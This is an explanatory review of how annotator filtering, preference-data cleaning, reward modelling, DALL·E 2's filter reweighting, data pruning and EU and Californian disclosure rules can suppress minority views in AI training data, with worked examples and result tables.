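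Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators by how much they agreed with one another, using only their labels and anonymous ID numbers. They studied 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. In 25 of these, there were no more annotators than labels per item, so each person counted as a group. In the other 15, they trained one model per group and combined the models' predictions by vote. On 11 datasets, this did better than a model trained on majority labels. But they measured success by how well each method reproduced the majority's labels, so the improvement isn't evidence that minority views survived.

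Ivey and colleagues suggest that NUTMEG could use groups of this kind, though they did not test this. But if several spammers always gave the same answer, they would look very similar and could end up in a group of their own. NUTMEG would then infer that their fixed answer was the group's true label and rate them as highly competent.

### Which disagreements are mistakes

Some researchers object to the search for one true label. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that the field wrongly treats people as "noisy sensors" of a single truth. They argue that majority votes silence minorities on questions such as whether a comment is toxic, and that developers can only achieve high agreement by eliminating people or labels that differ. The last claim is too strong, because nearly everyone asked to count the words in a short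 sentence will agree without any filtering. The review describes themes in the literature but doesn't estimate how often filters remove sincere dissenters.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that some disagreement between labelers is simply error. They place tasks on a scale of subjectivity. A different answer is a mistake when the task is to count how often the name Susan appears in a document, but identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would preserve the resulting disagreement. They would not keep every answer, though, because people also get tired and misread instructions on subjective tasks. They recommend preventing these mistakes with practice rounds, short tasks and clear instructions.

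Stricter rules can increase agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers focused on getting annotators to agree. The study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime series.

Researchers can identify some mistakes without comparing anyone to the majority, by asking annotators to review their own labels. For *VariErr NLI*, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs, and explained each label. Two months later, they assessed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the results to compare two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds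 of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items than for others. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items.

Many of the labels that a consensus-based filter flagged as errors would therefore be on items where people had defensible reasons to differ. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotators' own labels to decide which items were ambiguous. With only four annotators, the study is also weak evidence about how often people in general make mistakes.

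Other evidence suggests that mistakes cause a minority of disagreements on subjective tasks, though not a negligible one. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements. Many were compatible answers, and most of the rest came from different but reasonable readings of a comment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

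Asking people to review their own answers takes extra time and won't catch a spammer who approves all their own answers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as how long someone spent on the task and how they answered questions with known answers. A person with unusual moral views can still pass a test question that asks which of two numbers is larger. Genuine annotators sometimes fail these checks for innocent reasons, but the results don't depend on whether most people share their opinions.

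These checks cannot recover an opinion that an annotator never gave. Munir and colleagues report that some workers, particularly in poorer countries, suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. If clients refuse to pay people whose answers differ from the majority's, later datasets may contain less dissent even before anyone filters them.

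## Cleaning the preference data used to align language models

Developers can also keep every annotator and clean the individual judgements. They often do this with preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, labelled with the one a person or model preferred. Developers use these pairs to teach a chatbot which answers are better, so a filter that removes unusual preferences can change the values the chatbot expresses.

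### From preference pairs to a reward model

Developers commonly train a reward model on the pairs and then use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. For each pair, training tries to minimise

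−log P(recorded choice)

so the scores shift until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two answers to a moral question, and 800 prefer A while 200 sincerely prefer B. The fitted probability of preferring A is 0.80, which requires a gap of log 4, or 1.39, between the answers' scores. If a filter wrongly flags 150 of the 200 B labels as errors and drops them, the probability rises to 800/850, or 0.94, and the gap doubles to 2.77. If the developer changes those 150 labels to A instead of dropping them, the probability becomes 0.95. In either case, the reward model is fitted as if about one person in twenty preferred B, when one in five did.

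### What counts as an unreliable preference

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. It uses the contamination model, treating each dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs. A pair is unreliable if the prompt or answers are poor, or if the label favours the worse answer. This definition assumes that one answer is genuinely better. That makes sense for an arithmetic question, but in the example it means that either 200 or 800 sincere people gave the wrong label.

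The 13 methods fall into three families:

- **A language model as judge.** GPT-4o scores both answers and flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.
- **Reward models.** One method trains eight models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs in which the preferred answer's average lead over the rejected one is smallest. Another uses six publicly available reward models, and flags a pair if most of them, or all of them, score the rejected answer higher.
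- **Heuristics.** Some methods keep the 6,000 most complex or varied prompts. Others measure how much a prompt helps a language model to predict the answer.

For most of the ways of flagging pairs, Yeh and Li tested both removing the flagged pairs and flipping their labels.

The method that trains models on the dataset itself is an outlier filter in the strict sense, because its scores depend on patterns in the same data. In the example, the preferred answer scores 1.39 higher than the rejected one in every pair labelled A and 1.39 lower in every pair labelled B. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% would delete 100 of the 200 B labels, and removing 20% would delete them all. Scoring with the six public models instead compares the labels with an outside standard, much as a quality filter compares web pages with Wikipedia.

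### Which methods improved results

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets. Crowd workers had labelled Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs) and HelpSteer2 (8,677), GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback (54,825), and people and AI had together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996). Yeh and Li then trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. They scored the results with a reward model that they had not used in the cleaning.

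| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Smallest leads, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

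Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average score on all four datasets. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rated answers from the model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as those from the model trained on the uncleaned data in 65% to 77% of cases. Ties counted as successes, so two equally good models would score above 50%.

Many of the other methods did not help. On UltraFeedback, only 3 of the 13 raised the average score. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data is best, but the average score peaked in that range in only three of the eight cases where they tested different percentages. The winning method was also less consistent with the four other language models they tried. It raised the average score on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF for all four, but lowered it on HelpSteer2 for three.

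Much of the improvement may be unrelated to dissent. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product information. Some of the labels were correct, which helps explain why flipping the flagged labels did harm.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but they did not measure any effect on minority preferences. They also acknowledge that they could not count how many good pairs each method discarded, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Their measures of success could hide the loss of minority viewpoints. If developers delete the preferences that six reward models disagree with, a seventh will probably give the resulting chatbot a higher score, whether or not the deleted preferences were sincere.

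### Corrections that most people would approve

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also treats disagreement with a reward model as a sign of error. It reports that a reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in open preference datasets, and uses this finding to support filtering.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes a better case for flipping labels, because it checked the corrections against human judgements. Its filter keeps a pair if two reward models agree with the label and otherwise flips the label. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its flips. With one weaker reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%. Flipping can therefore work much better than it did for Yeh and Li, if the reward models are good enough.

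However, human agreement with a flipped label is weak evidence that the original label was a mistake. If a filter changed all 200 B labels in the example to A, a randomly chosen reviewer would have an 80% chance of approving each change, even though every change misreports what somebody sincerely preferred.

A method can also suppress a minority preference without deleting or flipping anything. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct for errors in people's ratings of single answers. For each answer, they let μ be the probability that a truly good answer gets a bad rating, and ν the probability that a truly bad answer gets a good one. Then

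P(good rating) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν

They estimate μ and ν using a small set of trusted ratings. Suppose 80% of people like an answer and the trusted ratings count it as good. If the method sets μ to 0.2 and ν to 0, the probability that the answer is truly good becomes 0.8/0.8, or 1. The dataset still contains every dislike, but the correction treats them all as errors.

Pan and colleagues illustrate their approach with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. Although they say that neither quality is always more important, they assume that the "true preference" is for practical help and treat the choices of people who value empathy more as noise. Their approach therefore treats the priorities reflected in the trusted ratings as the true ones.

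The usual tests can show that a method copes with wrong labels, but not that it keeps sincere ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, tests a related method by flipping labels artificially and measuring how well the reward model predicts the original ones.

### What a minority loses without any filter

A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so a minority can lose influence even if developers keep all the data. In the example, the unfiltered reward model correctly records that one person in five prefers B, but a chatbot trained on its scores may still almost never give B.

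Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The strength of the penalty is a number, β. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, then in theory the best trade-off is to give A

(0.80/0.20)^(1/β)

times as often as B. When β is 1, that is 4 times as often, which matches the population. When β is 0.1, the value Yeh and Li used for DPO, it is about a million times as often. Dropping the 150 dissenting labels would raise this to about a trillion, but a user would never notice the difference. With a weak penalty, averaging has already removed the minority's answer from the chatbot's output, although the minority's preference is still in the data for anyone who wants to use it differently.

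Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this averaging in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when the data don't reveal what makes annotators differ, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

Ranking answers by their average win rate doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B wins even though most people prefer A. If a filter drops half of the judgements that go against the majority on each pair, A beats each of the others 75% of the time and B's average falls to 62.5%, so A wins instead.

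Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide distribution as a sign that people judged the answer by different standards. But a filter that had already dropped 150 of the 200 dissenting labels would have removed most of the disagreement the method is meant to detect.

### When the answers are too alike

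Minority preferences can also be lost before anyone labels a pair, because people can only choose between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell their spouse about an affair, and both candidate answers recommend confessing, one gently and one bluntly. An annotator who would recommend keeping quiet can choose only by tone. A perfect filter will keep the label because the annotator chose sincerely, but the label won't show the annotator's view of confession.

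Zhang and colleagues found that the usual ways of collecting preference data were insufficient for learning the diversity of human preferences, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary around the world. They attribute this to the similarity of the candidate answers, and propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer among the candidates makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with simple changes to the prompts, which greatly improved how well alignment methods learned differing preferences. They then used the approach to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries.

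### Keeping the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the choice of raters and the handling of disagreement affect the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers, mostly to prompts about gender, on five qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

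Some groups gave systematically different ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings and found small but statistically significant effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

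People in the same group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44. A model trained on one group's ratings therefore still averages over many different opinions.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared the resulting models with untrained ones.

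| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. The first conclusion is plausible. The small number of unanimous ratings may partly explain why they did worst, but it doesn't explain why averaging beat the most common rating, since both methods produce one rating per answer. A simpler explanation for that gap is that the majority vote may often have amounted to picking one person's rating, because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting and picking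 one person's rating did give similar results.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker because the experiment measured toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, and not whether the models retained minority judgements. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, although it hides who disagreed. Even the complete set had already been filtered. Attention checks, a minimum completion time and a search for uniform answers had removed about a quarter of the recruits.

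### A filter that keeps the dissent

Developers can also use a reward model's scores to find minority preferences and keep them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The data came from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by people around the world. The researchers began with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data.

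Their filter removed pairs on which the global model already agreed with a country's annotators, leaving a third to a half of the data. The majority-vote cleaning in Yeh and Li's benchmark would tend to delete the pairs that this filter keeps.

Oh and colleagues then gave less weight to the pairs on which the disagreement was strongest. In the simplest version, the weight is

probability of the country's choice / probability of the other answer

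according to the global model, up to a maximum of 1. If the global model gives A a probability of 0.80, a pair in which the country's annotator preferred B gets a weight of 0.20/0.80, or a quarter. If somebody had previously cleaned the global model's data and raised that probability to 0.94, the weight would be only a sixteenth. Cleaning the global data can therefore weaken a minority's influence even on a model built for that minority.

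They tested the method with two global models, OpenAssistant and Tülu 3. The table gives the average accuracy at predicting the preferences of people from the seven countries.

| Training data | OpenAssistant, all test pairs | OpenAssistant, test pairs that contradict the global model | Tülu 3, all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtered | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
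| Weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

With filtering alone, the models performed worse than chance. They had trained only on cases where the global model was wrong about the country's preferences, so they probably learned to predict the opposite of the global model even when the country's annotators agreed with it. Uncontroversial preferences are therefore worth keeping in the training data, even for a model meant to represent a minority.

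Combining the filter with the weights worked slightly better than using all the data for OpenAssistant, but slightly worse for Tülu 3. With OpenAssistant, it also raised accuracy on the country's distinctive preferences from 27.4% to 40.6%. Tuning the settings improved overall accuracy a little more but lost most of the gain on distinctive preferences.

In a separate test with OpenAssistant, Oh and colleagues found that the choice of pairs affected accuracy, which was 63.7% when the global model's scores determined which pairs to keep and 60.3% when they kept the same number at random and applied the same weighting. The method also brought the reward model's scores closer to national survey answers, raising average similarity across four countries from 83.0% to 89.7%. But the researchers had picked countries where the method had already done well on the conversations, and similarity still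 fell slightly in Australia.

The weighting relies on the assumption that a preference is more likely to be an error if it strongly contradicts the global model. This is reasonable when annotators are careless, but it means that a country's most distinctive opinions get the least weight. Oh and colleagues also caution that disagreeing with a global model does not prove that a preference reflects an authentic cultural value, and that treating each country as one group can obscure minorities within it. If a tenth of Chileans hold a view that most Chileans reject, a reward model for Chile will average their preferences with everyone else's.

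## Correcting a filter's skew: DALL·E 2 and later methods

Developers can also keep a filter and correct the imbalance it leaves in the data. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, a model that turned written descriptions into pictures. Its filters for sexual and violent content had removed images of women more often than images of men, so OpenAI measured the difference and gave some of the remaining images extra weight in training. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, an OpenAI blog post from June 2022, describes the problem and the correction.

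These content filters deleted images for what they showed, whether or not such images were rare. But the correction depends only on comparing the dataset before and after filtering, so developers could also use it after an outlier filter.

### How OpenAI found the problem

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise sexual and violent images and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, even if that meant deleting many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters deleted about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images were harmless. Even if the dataset had only 200 million images, the filters would have deleted more than five million harmless ones.

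To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more images of men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

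The filters used only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate way to measure the effect. It counted how often certain words appeared in the captions before filtering, after filtering, and after reweighting the remaining images.

| Word in captions | Change after filtering | Change after filtering and reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | −14% | −1% |
| "man" | −6% | +1% |

The last column follows The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, because OpenAI's post seems to swap the two words in its final figures.

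Filtering cut the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 8.5%, and reweighting reduced that drop to about 2%. The original drop seems too small to explain why women almost vanished from the model's pictures of chief executives. Either the filters removed many more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model exaggerated a modest imbalance.

### Turning a classifier into weights

In OpenAI's example of the correction, half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a filter deletes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining photographs then show cats. Counting each remaining dog photograph twice in training restores the even split.

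Real images don't fall into such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to find the affected ones. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and the classifier learned to estimate which dataset an image came from. Each image in the filtered dataset then got a weight of

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog image has a 60% probability of coming from the unfiltered data and a weight of 1.5. A cat image has a weight of 0.75, half as much.

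OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple. A classifier that had learned exactly which images the filters delete would give every remaining image the same weight, because the filters had kept them all, and the reweighting would change nothing. A simpler classifier instead learns which broad categories lost many images.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. The frequencies of most words OpenAI had counted also moved back towards their original levels. But the correction only undid the filters' effect, and the unfiltered model had also drawn more men than women as chief executives.

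The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI changed the filters themselves for the next version. It loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images, which kept more data and reduced the bias against generating women. An early version of DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, though it is unclear whether the looser filters contributed to this. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' requests.

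### What weights can't restore

Suppose a filter removes some images from a dataset of 1,000 images in three groups. Each group's weight here is its number of images before filtering divided by its number after, which gives the same proportions as OpenAI's formula.

| Group | Images before | Images after | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 880 | 1.02 | 900 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
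| C | 10 | 0 | None | 0 |

Reweighting restores group B's original influence but can't help group C, because the filter deleted all of group C's images. The developer would have to put some of them back or collect new ones.

Reweighting does not fully restore even group B, because the model learns from 30 different images instead of 90, and those 30 may be unusual for the group. If a filter deletes eight dissenting answers from a community of ten people and keeps the two that match the majority, a weight of 5 restores the community's size in the dataset but makes all ten people appear to agree with the majority.

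Reweighting can also restore the influence of images that the filter was right to remove. A bad image that the filter missed will resemble the ones it caught, so the classifier may give it a high weight. If a filter catches 98 of 100 planted images and the classifier can identify them as a type, the remaining two could each get a weight of about 50 and together count as much as the original 100. A simple classifier like OpenAI's might not detect such a small category, but it might also miss an equally small genuine group.

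### Deciding how much of each class to keep

Developers also delete data to save computing time, a practice called data pruning. They look for examples that add little to training, even if nothing is wrong with them, but pruning can be just as uneven as filtering. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested several pruning methods on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. One of the best methods by average accuracy had deleted entire classes by the time it had cut the dataset to a tenth of its original size.

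Their own method, DRoP, keeps more of the classes that a model finds difficult. It trains a preliminary model on all the data and measures the model's error rate on each class, using examples held back from training. The share of class k to keep is

d_k = d × e_k / ē

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, e_k is the error rate on that class and ē is the average error rate. If the formula gives more than 100%, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides what is left among the others. Within each class, it deletes examples at random.

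For two classes of 1,000 images each, with error rates of 10% and 30%, DRoP keeps half the data by taking 250 images from the easier class and 750 from the harder one. To keep three-quarters, it takes 500 from the easier class and all 1,000 from the harder one.

Vysogorets and colleagues justify the idea with a toy problem in which a single cut-off separates two equally large classes, one twice as spread out as the other. The cut-off with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. If the developer keeps twice as many examples of the spread-out class as of the compact one, the best cut-off shifts and both error rates become 9.1%. The average error on the original mix rises only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

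It matters that the deletion is random, because deleting the most typical examples of each class would hardly move the cut-off. That method also removes more of the compact class, but it leaves the examples near the cut-off in place.

When DRoP deleted half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average performance fell by less than 6%. Keeping all the data and giving difficult classes more weight raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Deleting well-chosen examples can therefore help the worst-performing class.

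But DRoP sets its quotas by class, so it doesn't specifically protect a minority within a class. If the classes are "blond" and "not blond", random deletion removes blond men at the same rate as blond women. On Waterbirds, DRoP did raise worst-group accuracy to about the level of methods such as Just Train Twice, but setting quotas for combinations of bird and background requires labels for both.

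### Balancing difficulty and variety

*D2 Pruning* (Maharana, Yadav and Bansal, 2023) selects individual examples instead of setting quotas. The method is meant to keep difficult examples without filling the dataset with near-copies.

1. Give each example a difficulty score, such as how often a model learns it and then gets it wrong again, and link it to its nearest neighbours.
2. Add part of each neighbour's score to the example's own. The part is exp(−γ × distance²), so close neighbours contribute more, and the developer sets γ.
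3. Keep the example with the highest total, subtract part of that total from each of its neighbours, and repeat.

For example, five nearly identical photographs might each have a difficulty of 1, while a sixth has a difficulty of 4 and no close neighbours. Step 2 increases each photograph's score by 90% of the score of each of its near-copies, which raises the five to 4.6 and leaves the sixth at 4. The method keeps one of the five, which cuts the other four to 0.46, and then keeps the sixth. An easy photograph of something rare, with a score of 1 and no close neighbours, would come next, ahead of the four remaining near-copies.

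This helps preserve rare genuine examples, but a mislabelled photograph can also be difficult and isolated, and the method would keep it too. Maharana and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when deleting up to 70% of the data, but those results are for overall performance, not performance on small groups.

### When keeping hard examples helps

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied small groups directly. They compared several ways of choosing a coreset, a small part of a dataset that stands in for the whole, from ten datasets that, like Waterbirds, contain a misleading clue. One method measured an example's difficulty by how far a model's predicted probabilities were from the correct label.

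The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the datasets when the coreset contained 40% of the data. The last column gives the accuracy when the developer knows every example's group and keeps equal numbers from each, as far as the data allow.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
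| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random choice on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. On CelebA, keeping the easiest examples did best by a wide margin. Some of the low figures come from models whose average accuracy also collapsed, so not all of the damage was specific to minorities.

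Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend favouring difficult examples if the coreset is large enough. On Waterbirds, difficult examples helped only when the coreset was larger than about 10% of the data. But following this advice with a 40% coreset would still have lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 20 points. A developer who doesn't know which groups exist can't tell in advance whether a dataset will behave like Waterbirds or like CelebA.

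Mislabeled examples also get high difficulty scores. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples improved worst-group accuracy in several very small coresets where keeping the hardest examples had failed badly.

Even with equal numbers from each group, the results depended on which members the coreset included. Choosing the hardest members of each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Coresets with equal groups did worse than a random sample on three of the ten datasets. Counting how many of a group's examples remain after filtering therefore isn't enough to show that the model will work well for that group.

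### What an audit would record

A useful audit would record the removal rate for each group, people's judgements of a sample of the removed items, and the model's performance on its worst-performing group when trained with and without the filter.

A group's removal rate is the share of its items that a filter deletes. OpenAI's word counts were an easy way to approximate it. An audit should cover every step that deletes data, including those that seem harmless. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its dataset as near-duplicate images, about five times as much as its content filters removed, but its published word counts cover only the content filters.

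A high removal rate for a group may be justified if its data contain more errors, so people need to read some of what the filter removed. They should sample each group separately, since a random sample can easily miss a small group. If readers find no wrongly removed items among 300, the true rate of wrongful removal could still be about 1%, which is 100,000 items for a filter that deletes ten million.

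To measure the effect on the model, developers can train it twice with the same settings, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. This is expensive for the largest models, so they would probably have to use smaller ones and assume the results carry over. Results for small groups are also noisy: with 180 test examples and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points. Developers would need several training runs and more test data to detect modest harm.

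### Missing labels, privacy and planted items

Most datasets don't record who belongs to which group. Counting captions worked for women because captions often use the word "woman", but few web pages state their author's religion or opinions. FairLOF, which corrects outlier scores, and NUTMEG, which corrects annotator ratings, also need group labels. Trusted reference sets can supply labels for a small part of the data, but only for groups that somebody thought to include.

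Collecting the labels creates a privacy problem. A list of contributors' religions, ethnic origins and political views could seriously harm them if it leaked, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. An outside auditor could hold the labels and publish only the rates for groups above a minimum size. That would protect individuals but leave out the smallest groups, which are the easiest for a filter to remove entirely.

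An attacker can also exploit any rule that protects small groups. Suppose a developer promises to keep at least 90% of the comments from every dialect, and an attacker adds 100 comments to a dialect that has 200 genuine ones. The filter can delete at most 30 of the 300, so at least 70 planted comments will survive even if it ranks them all as more suspicious than the genuine ones. DRoP has a similar weakness. If planted labels make a class harder to predict, its quota rises, and because DRoP deletes at random within the class, planted examples are as likely to survive as genuine ones. Developers can reduce this risk by checking where the data came from before they apply a quota.

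### What EU and Californian law require

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish any of these measurements. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces their disclosure laws partly to earlier proposals for documenting datasets, including labels meant to help developers avoid incomplete or biased training data.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Companies must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for instance with keyword lists or classifiers, but this description does not include "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". Other details of data processing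 are optional, and exactly how companies curate their data stays confidential. Companies would therefore not have to describe a filter that deletes pages for poor style.

The summary's figures for the size of the training data also refer to what remains after processing, so readers can't use them to work out what a filter removed. Companies must explain how they selected data only if they used part of a large public dataset, and even then they need only indicate their general approach. This is little detail, given that one aim of the notice is to help other businesses assess the diversity of the data and protect people from discrimination. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future says it had asked for enough detail about filtering, sampling and annotation to support research on bias, and warns that companies could satisfy the rule on illegal content with boilerplate.

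Regulators are entitled to more information. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the Act's rules for technical documentation, which must explain how the company obtained, selected and curated its data, including methods such as cleaning and filtering. This documentation is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not the public. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary for those models.

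California's *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. This covers quality filters as well as filters for illegal content, so it goes further in that respect than the EU's public summary. But a developer could probably comply by writing only that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety. PYMNTS describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets, and is appealing a federal court's March 2026 ruling against it.

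*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detailed lists of a dataset's contents would still not make companies accountable. Developers build datasets through a long series of improvised decisions, but disclosures written afterwards make the process look orderly and the decisions inevitable. Readers learn roughly what is in a dataset but not why, and can't compare how it affects different populations.

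The legal texts support this point for filtering, since developers do not have to explain in either public summary why they chose a particular threshold or what the filter discarded. Companies have some reason to keep a filter's exact rules secret, because attackers who know them can evade the filter more easily. Publishing removal rates by group would help attackers much less, and it would reveal side effects that a company's stated reasons cannot, such as the effect of OpenAI's filters on women.

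## Does losing unusual data mean losing minority values?

Removal rates by group would show whose data a filter discards, but not whether any values disappear with it. To get from lost data to lost values, an argument needs four premises:

1. Minority values show up as unusual data.
2. Filters remove that data at higher rates than other data.
3. The removal changes what the finished model says or can represent.
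4. That change is a loss worth preventing.

All four have to hold for the same data, and often they don't.

### Rare opinions in ordinary prose

Minority values are most clearly unusual when a filter uses only people's answers, because a dissenting label is rare by definition. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters based on agreement remove sincere dissenters.

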